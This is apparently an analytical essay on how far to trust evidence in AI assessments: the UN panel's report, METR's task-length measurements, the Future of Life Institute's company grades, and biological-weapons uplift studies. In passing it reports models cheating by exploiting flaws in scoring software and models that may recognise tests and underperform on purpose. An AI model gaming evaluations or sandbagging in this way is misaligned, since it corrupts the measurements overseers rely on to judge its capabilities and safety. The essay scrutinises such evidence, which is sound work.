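| AI developers generate 75% of their new code with AI | A blog post by Google's chief executive | Google describing its own work |
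| Mythos found flaws that had survived decades of review | Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic describing its own product |
| Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose from 20 to 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 | Mozilla | User of the product |

The sources in the table deserve different amounts of trust. Mozilla had to fix the flaws, so it had a practical reason to check that they were real. The claim about code is weaker because the panel generalized one company's statement to "AI developers". The panel did include the word "reportedly", but the plural still suggests more than one company.

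Some company claims in the report come from outside the leading AI laboratories. In the chapter on health, the panel says that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" sorted patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a foreign rival. The panel cites a trade-press article about a product of the Russian company SberHealth, but doesn't name the company in the text or say who ran the comparison.

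### The objection from Umeå

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel shared the weakness it had identified. Their paper, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, agreed with the warning about developers' safety assessments but objected that the panel's capability claims "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In their view, a panel that calls self-assessment a structural weakness cannot rely on such evidence without saying how it corrects for it.

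Part of this objection conflates two kinds of evidence. The panel's warning is about safety tests, where a developer usually gains by finding its model harmless, so the concern is that the tests missed something. Most of the company evidence the panel relies on is about capabilities, where a developer gains by finding its model impressive, so the concern is that the claims are inflated. In cybersecurity these concerns conflict, since a more dangerous model is also a more impressive one. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which probably reduced its sales and makes its claims somewhat more believable, although the restriction was also good publicity.

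Still, Tucker and colleagues are right that the UN Scientific Panel on AI does not correct benchmark scores in either direction. Its chart of rising scores appears one page before a list of reasons to distrust them: models may have memorised the answers, tests may have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and some models can recognise a test and might do worse on purpose. The panel never applies this list to the chart. Memorised answers would make the scores too high and deliberate underperformance would make them too low, so readers can't work out the net effect on their own.

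The authors also have a connection to the panel, which they disclose. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The doubling time is a good test of the objection because the UN Scientific Panel on AI bases a forecast on it. In its executive summary, the panel reports that "one study" found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete is doubling every four to seven months. If this continues, the panel says, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

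The study is METR's. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually several times each. Agents tend to succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and to fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is exactly 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours should therefore complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may take much less or much more time than that.

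The panel never mentions the 50% threshold, so readers may take "can accomplish" to mean that a system does such tasks reliably. An employer who needs a task done correctly 99 times in 100 would have to look at much shorter tasks.

The range "four to seven months" seems to combine an older, slower trend with a newer, faster one, though it is also easy to misread as a margin of error. A chart later in the report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. The choice of rate matters for forecasts. Going from tasks of one working day (eight hours) to tasks of one working month (about 160 hours) takes 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at the faster end of the panel's range and 30 at the slower end.

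### How counting cheats changes the answer

When a model cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software instead of doing the task, METR also has to decide whether to count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the stakes. In this example, a model cheats in 20% of its attempts at every task length, and its rate of honest success falls by ten percentage points each time the length doubles.

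| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheats | Failures | Score if cheating fails | Score if cheats are left out | Score if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 20% | 30% | **50%** | 62.5% | 70% |
| 32 hours | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | **50%** | 60% |
| 64 hours | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 37.5% | **50%** |

The same attempts by the same model give a horizon of 16, 32 or 64 hours. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the score greatly changes the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

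In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly 4.6 doublings, which is 18 to 32 months of progress at the panel's doubling rate.

This doesn't refute the doubling time, because the trend covers many models over several years and one disputed model at the end changes the slope only a little. But a forecast has to start from the newest models, which are now the hardest to score. If newer models also cheat more than older ones did, the choice of scoring rule would affect the recent trend as well.

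Tucker and colleagues' objection only partly applies to this claim. METR is not a developer, and it chose the tasks and the scoring rule itself. "Developer-adjacent" is fair to the extent that METR needs companies' permission to test models before release. But the largest known uncertainty in the GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from the decision about how to treat cheating, which a completely independent laboratory would also face. Explaining that decision would have helped the panel's readers more than labelling METR's affiliations, though the panel could easily have done both.

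### One measurement, cited many times

The UN Scientific Panel on AI lists METR's work in its references as a March 2025 post, a conference paper and a web page updated in May 2026. It cites the first two in its opening chapter and the web page in a later one. It also prints a chart of METR's time horizons, adapted from Epoch AI. The executive summary refers to METR's work as "one study", without a name or reference number, so a reader who later sees the paper, the web page and the chart could mistake them for three further findings that agree with it.

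All of them trace back to METR's measurement programme. The extra publications have some value, because conference reviewers examined the method and Epoch AI separately estimated how fast the trend was moving. But if METR's tasks were unrepresentative of real work, all of the publications would share that error.

The other half of that chart is better corroboration. It shows that Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by 15.3 points a year since. The index uses different tests and scoring, and it also shows progress speeding up. It can't confirm a doubling time in hours because it doesn't measure task length.

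The panel and the International AI Safety Report both cite METR, and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report as well. The two assessments also share a chair, Bengio. An official who consults both may mistake their shared view of AI agents for the separate conclusions of two international bodies. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report in seven places under two reference numbers, so one document looks like two in its reference list.

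Bengio's double role is public, few people know this literature better, and it is proper for a scientist to cite a large review that he led. But his double role makes the assessments less useful as checks on each other. If he has misjudged a body of evidence, the mistake may appear in both, and their agreement would then make it more convincing. As with the earlier example of reports that merely cite a company's system card, the second assessment should raise a reader's confidence only to the extent that its authors checked the evidence themselves.

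Claims also tend to lose their qualifications when they are repeated. *‘The science is here’*, a UN News article about the launch, says agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks", leaving out the original prediction's condition that the trend must continue. In the United Nations press release, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill describes the report's findings about AI's unequal benefits as "independently verified". A panel that summarises published research in three months can judge whether findings are credible, but it hasn't verified them in the usual sense.

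### Declaring interests

A panel member who takes instructions from nobody may still have an interest in a company, such as shares, research funding or the hope of a job there. The UN Scientific Panel on AI lists its members by country without giving their employers. On its *Panel Members* page, the United Nations says they come from academia, civil society, governments, the private sector and other backgrounds. When the General Assembly appointed them, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

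The panel also acknowledges money and other support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel does not disclose the amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of members' interests, but they say this is not evidence of capture. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, likewise thought the panel's claims to independence needed more support.

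On 25 September 2026, the British outlet Byline Times made a stronger accusation, claiming that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These are the outlet's claims. An acknowledged conflict would not show that anyone changed a finding, but readers need to know about it to judge whether someone might have.

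Other scientific bodies have dealt with experts' conflicts of interest for longer, and Tucker and colleagues compare three of them. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, puts its experts' individual disclosure forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them.

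The European Medicines Agency's approach lets a journalist compare an expert's interests with the products under review. Under the IPCC's approach, the public has to trust the committee, although experts may be franker about their finances on a form that won't be published. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel publish itemised declarations and set up a standing committee with rules for when members must withdraw. Doing both seems right because the panel's subject is a few very rich companies.

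It is less clear who would make such rules. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution. The resolution doesn't set out how the panel should set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides these rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN briefing, an official said the resolution does require safeguards against such conflicts.

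In the IPCC's plenary, governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the IPCC's most serious independence problem. The UN panel could publish declarations without copying the plenary and giving governments that power. Readers would still not know whether a member with ties to Anthropic had drafted the passage on Mythos, because the Preliminary Report doesn't say who wrote which part.

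## The AI Safety Index: grading companies on what they publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a new edition about twice a year, and the fourth appeared in July 2026. Its staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts use it to grade the companies. Unlike the two international assessments, which describe AI in general, the index compares companies, mostly using the companies' own documents.

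### Choosing companies, indicators and evidence

To choose companies, the institute started with Arena's leaderboard of AI models from 11 April 2026. It looked for companies that had released the most capable models and were still investing in new ones, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no model near the top on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

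The institute grades all nine companies on the same 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. It carried over 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and on military use. Some indicators cover tests of models, while others cover company conduct, such as lobbying or signing a voluntary code.

Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, executives' interviews and testimony, results on outside benchmarks, and press reports. They preferred a company's own documents to secondary reporting, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. The index grades Claude Opus 4.7 rather than Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Fable 5 was released later in June.

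The institute acknowledges the limits of this evidence. It can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely discloses little. It knows almost nothing about how well companies protect their models from theft, and it may undervalue things that leave few documents behind, such as safety culture.

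### From evidence to grades

Reviewers received a grading sheet for each domain that summarised the evidence on each company. They graded only the domains they knew well and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential.

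| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
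| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round scores down, since it gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ (2.3) even though the score is nearer to a B- (2.7). It gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is consistent with rounding down, because OpenAI's 2.28 is just below 2.3, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C.

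Some of these letter grades could easily have been different. If one of four reviewers had graded a company a full letter higher in one domain, its domain score would have risen by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, enough to lift Anthropic to a B- or OpenAI to a C+. The two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's judgment.

An average score can also hide an important change. Reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, and Axios led its coverage with this. Yet all four scored higher than in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. OpenAI rose from 2.10 to 2.28, for example, and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01. The institute has changed some indicators and added a reviewer since that edition, so the rises may mean little.

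### One indicator, two companies

"Dangerous Capability Evaluations" is one of the six indicators in the risk assessment domain. It covers whether a company tests its models before release for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computers.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers biological and chemical risks on pages 21 to 28. The institute's staff condensed those pages into one table cell, which gives OpenAI's conclusion (the model has "High" capability but is below "Critical"), its reasons and nine sources of evidence. These include 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, 108 questions about laboratory protocols with a comparison score from 19 PhD-level experts, and tests by outside organisations. Similar cells cover hacking, automated AI research and deception, while the cell for manipulation is marked "Not Mentioned".

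xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covers both biology and hacking on pages 3 and 4. Its biology cell lists five areas of knowledge and gives no overall risk level. The hacking cell lists two benchmarks, and the cell for automated AI research reads "Not Mentioned".

Reviewers read these cells together with the evidence for the other five indicators, such as elicitation, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. They then gave each company a letter grade, where C means partial assessments with little external input and D means fragmented assessments with none. OpenAI averaged a C+ and xAI a D-. Two reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing, while another found "gaping holes" in xAI's, including weak elicitation and the missing data on AI research.

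Reviewers grade whole domains, so outsiders can't calculate how much the missing tests lowered xAI's grade, or whether the empty manipulation cell lowered OpenAI's. The biology cell lists which tests OpenAI ran and how many questions they had, but none of GPT-5.5's scores. A reviewer would have had to open the card to find out how the model did. A long list of tests can therefore look like strong evidence whatever the results were.

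### When a company publishes nothing

DeepSeek's cells read "Not Mentioned" for all five kinds of risk, and its grade for risk assessment is an F. On the institute's scale, an F means that there is no credible assessment and that serious harm is uncontrolled. DeepSeek's silence is good evidence that it has no credible assessment but much weaker evidence of uncontrolled harm.

Whether a company publishes is still some evidence of how well it tests, because a company that tests thoroughly usually wants people to know. In an invented example, 50 of 100 companies test thoroughly, and 40 of those publish a convincing report, as do five of the others. Of the 55 that don't publish, only ten (18%) test thoroughly, so it would usually be right to assume that a silent company doesn't. Of the 45 that publish, 40 (89%) test thoroughly. Rewarding disclosure works only while convincing reports are hard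 to write without thorough testing. If poor testers learned to write them and 20 published one, only 67% of the companies that publish would be thorough testers.

The Future of Life Institute's sheets for the 2025 edition encouraged length by counting the pages each company spent on severe risks: 36 for Anthropic, 16 for OpenAI, one for Meta and none for DeepSeek. The 2026 sheets instead summarise each company's conclusions, reasons and methods, which is a better guide than page counts. Meta went from one page to more than 50 in its report on a new model, Muse Spark. The institute says Meta also ran more internal and external tests, so the improvement seems to go beyond its writing.

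Reviewers can use outside tests to grade a company that publishes little. Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment, but one of its Qwen models scored 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of harmful answers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored slightly lower, at 0.97 and 0.96. On a test of whether models refuse hazardous virology questions, where lower scores are better, the Qwen model scored 99.5 and Anthropic's scored 42.3. With these results available, reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud a C- for current harms.

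Scores from outside the companies need checking too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly zero on HELM Safety's test of social bias, probably because the scoring software failed to read its answers. The model's average of 0.87 is correct only if that zero is left out, and the sheet contains no explanation for the omission.

The institute does not always mark a company down for publishing nothing. If a company doesn't say whether outsiders can download or retrain its best model, staff assume that they can't, which counts in the company's favour. This is reasonable because a public release would be hard to hide. Reviewers disagreed about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation.

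A company that publishes little may have told a government more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. An F therefore doesn't show whether a company shared its test details privately or ran no tests. As laws begin to require disclosure, it should become easier to tell why a company has published little.

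### Survey answers as evidence

To fill gaps in the public record, the institute sent companies a survey on 20 April 2026. Sixteen of its 34 questions were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about the use of new models inside the company, and nine about safety teams and practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so companies earn some credit for helping the institute.

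The institute describes no procedure for verifying the survey answers, and at least one answer needed checking. The survey asked whether the company had released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had changed the model afterwards and described all the changes in its documentation. But it wrote in the comment box that the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor. The grading sheet repeats the chosen option without the comment. Reviewers also received the full survey, so a careful reviewer could have noticed the contradiction.

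Google DeepMind's comment also appears word for word in OpenAI's column, including its mention of Gemini. This looks like a copying error, and it means readers can't see what OpenAI answered. According to the sheet, Z.ai said it had released the version it tested but gives no details of any tests, so outsiders can't check that claim.

Other answers are easier to trust, either because readers can check them or because a company has little reason to invent them. OpenAI and Anthropic linked to their public whistleblowing policies. OpenAI also admitted that it had no written policy requiring it to alert an outside authority if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, and that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many OpenAI employees were using the model.

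However, disclosure can expose a company to criticism. The institute's report criticises OpenAI for testing too late and calls it the only company to disclose the timing, but Meta also answered the question about timing, saying that its outside tests came first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the question blank, and the report does not single them out on this point.

The survey also asked about ties between companies and their outside testers, which was useful because *Audit Cards* (2025) had found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. OpenAI said it had no financial ties to METR or to the American and British government institutes. It did not say the same of three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which suggests that it paid them.

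### What a system card needs before an outsider can grade it

A system card can run to more than 100 pages and still leave out what a reader needs to judge a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a checklist for biological and chemical tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. In plain terms, an outsider needs to know:

- **The threat:** which step towards a weapon the test represents. A high score on a biology quiz means little without this.
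- **The test:** how many questions it has, who wrote the answers, and whether people or software marked them.
- **The elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were off, and what tools it had.
- **The result:** the model's score and how much it varied between runs.
- **The comparison:** how experts or novices score on the same questions.
- **The interpretation:** what the developer concludes, and what result would have changed its mind.

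One test in the GPT-5.5 card shows why the comparison with experts matters. It has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and an expert who did better than 80% of the others scored 36.4%. Without that figure, a reader might think a score of 40% was poor.

The interpretation category most concerned Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs two websites that track companies' safety work, one of which supplies evidence for the index. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, particularly on biology and hacking. He added that the companies draw out too little of their models' capabilities in testing and share too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters.

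*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives the example of OpenAI's 2025 model o3. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so o3 had not crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold. OpenAI reported four biology tests. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion from these results, or what result would have changed it.

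OpenAI could plausibly reply that answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, so a model might beat experts on these tests and still be of little use to a novice. But if so, the tests could never show that a model was dangerous, and therefore couldn't show that it was safe either.

Later cards partly fix this by claiming less. According to the Future of Life Institute's summaries, OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability and argues only that it is below "Critical", on the grounds that it missed thresholds set in advance on tests of laboratory work and biological design. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether a model has crossed its lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons, and it applies strong safeguards to Opus 4.7. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute to such threats.

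These companies now have to show that their safeguards work, which requires different tests from explaining why high scores are reassuring. For some other risks, the old problem remains. Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.7 can't automate its AI research rests partly on a company officer's judgment, formed by talking to employees and watching them work. That may be better evidence than a benchmark, but outsiders can't reproduce it. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that tests for hidden or hostile aims in models are also less reliable than system cards suggest.

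### The grader's own interests

The Future of Life Institute wants stricter control of AI, and poor grades help its case. It publicised them in its newsletter, which has more than 44,000 subscribers, joking that no company had made the honour roll (*AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, 2025).

The index's main protection against bias is its review panel. The seven panel members decide the grades, so the Future of Life Institute's staff can't mark down a company they dislike. The institute says it chose the members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li and the governance specialist Robert Trager.

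But they choose the panel, the indicators and the evidence, and they write the report. The choice of question can sway the result, as in sponsored medical research. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. That is a political position that a careful company could reject.

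The panel does little to balance this, since several members share the institute's concerns. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur leads a group that lobbies for regulation. People who have worked on these dangers are also best able to judge a company's tests, so a panel without them would probably be worse. A reviewer from the insurance or aviation industry would have experience with risk without the same stake in the debate.

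Grading companies on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control, lowers their overall grades but barely affects how the leaders compare. The institute says that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this domain. No company scored above a D+ on it. By a rough calculation from the published grades, dropping it would raise Anthropic to about 2.9 (a B-) and OpenAI to about 2.4 (a C+), and the top four companies would stay in the same order.

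A company that thinks its grade is unfair can also check the evidence in the grading sheets, which the institute publishes. Readers can use the same sheets to find the missing comment from Google DeepMind. Without each reviewer's grades, though, a company can't tell whether the whole panel marked it down or only one member did.

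## Biological weapons risk: company tests against a randomized trial

Assessors of biological risk often consider whether AI could help people with little training make a weapon that they couldn't make with the internet alone. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by having novices write plans, and those who used its newest model scored more than twice as high as those without it. A much larger randomized trial in February 2026 tested novices' laboratory work and found no clear benefit from AI. An assessor can make the risk look large or small by citing only one of these studies.

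### Anthropic's test of written plans

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes an "uplift trial" in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, without doing any laboratory work. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

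The control group scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4. Anthropic reports uplift as the ratio of each model group's score to the control group's, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All the participants still made critical errors.

According to Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to be reassuring. That was sensible with groups this small, because the ratio would have been about 2.9 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. In the card, Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 points but doesn't explain what that margin means. If it is the spread among individuals, a rough calculation with nine people per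 group gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 3.6 for the ratio. Other common interpretations of the margin make the interval wider.

More seriously, this trial could not have reached the upper threshold, which Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, however much the model helped. The control group scored 25%, so the ratio couldn't exceed 4 even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, reaching it would have required a score of 105%.

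Anthropic also considered other tests, which pointed in different directions.

| Test of Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' written plans | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks for the model alone | Below 50% rules out concern, above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as an older model already was |
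| Questions on weapons knowledge | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |

Deloitte worked on several of these tests. Its staff wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the long tasks. They also spent three days questioning the models about weapons, and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. If Deloitte was wrong about what makes weapons hard to build, that mistake could therefore have affected several results.

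Still, Anthropic published a number that outsiders can criticise. *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute, lists this trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers.

### The inference from "we could not rule it out"

Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and rule-in tests, where a high score shows that it has one. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human participants. If a model scores too high on a rule-out test, the result is no longer evidence that the model is safe, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either.

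Anthropic responded by releasing Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of protections. These are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Other developers reasoned similarly that year. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as a precaution, though it lacked "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning in its tests.

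These decisions came close together because companies could no longer rely on an older argument for safety. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, explains in a post for METR (2026) that companies could once cite biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts. By 2025, models were beating experts on most of these benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision to activate the stricter protections.

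The test results support adding safeguards, but not a claim that Opus 4 was dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that safeguards cost a company 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. If that chance is still 10% after testing, the model is probably harmless, but the company should add the safeguards anyway.

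"We could not rule it out" also depends as much on the tests as on the model, since a company with weak tests can't rule out much. When paraphrased, it can easily sound like a finding. Perrigo opened his TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, with a statement he attributed to Anthropic's chief scientist, that the newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists. This is a fair paraphrase, but readers can't tell from "might" whether the chance is 2% or 60%.

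### A trial in a physical laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI, then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a stocked laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

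The trial had five tasks, all using harmless materials. Three "core" tasks stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
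|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks and reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where it narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but reached it among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one such result could be due to chance.

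The researchers registered their plan before the trial began, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. The researchers later made some changes to the plan. For example, they lowered the standard for success in virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI.

### Why a moderate effect remains possible

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, AI would have looked slightly helpful. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

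Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

If AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would find no significant effect 64% of the time, compared with about 95% if AI had no effect. Under the rule for updating odds from the earlier example about company reports, someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a 40% chance after a non-significant result. If the comparison were between a tripling and no effect, the tripling would have about a 22% chance. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate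 from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Because so few people had completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues added a statistical model after the trial that pools all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This post-hoc analysis deserves less weight than a planned one.

An assessor could take either "AI raised success by 42%" or "AI had no significant effect" from the same paper, and either would mislead. The interval includes a modest drop in success, no effect and a doubling, but a very large benefit is unlikely, at least for these people, tasks and models.

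The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might spend much longer learning to use AI well. But the laboratory came with equipment and materials, so the trial can't show whether AI would help someone obtain them. The tasks were also separate and partly simplified, whereas an attacker would have to combine them.

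*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with another study from the same month, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it. That study used models of the same generation, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference in results. More likely, AI helps people much more with answering questions and writing plans than with the physical work. Anthropic's result would fit this pattern too.

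### Who paid for the trial and supplied the models

The laboratory trial received grants from the Frontier Model Forum (an AI industry consortium), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say they consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations, and declare no competing interests.

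The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Customers can't normally switch these classifiers off, so the trial probably needed the companies' cooperation.

AI developers have an interest in a finding that their products don't help people make weapons. Random assignment, blind assessment and a registered plan left the funders little room to change the result once the trial had begun. Any influence they had was more likely over the question, such as the decision to study novices rather than trained biologists. The board's power over publication is also a possible concern, though a board with biosecurity experts has good reason to check such a paper for dangerous details.

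Anthropic had much more control over its own test. It set the thresholds, hired the graders and decided what to publish. It says in its card that it keeps some weapons thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, but it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. The result was awkward for a company about to release a model, so Anthropic is less likely to have deliberately distorted it in the model's favour.

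### How the International AI Safety Report words the finding

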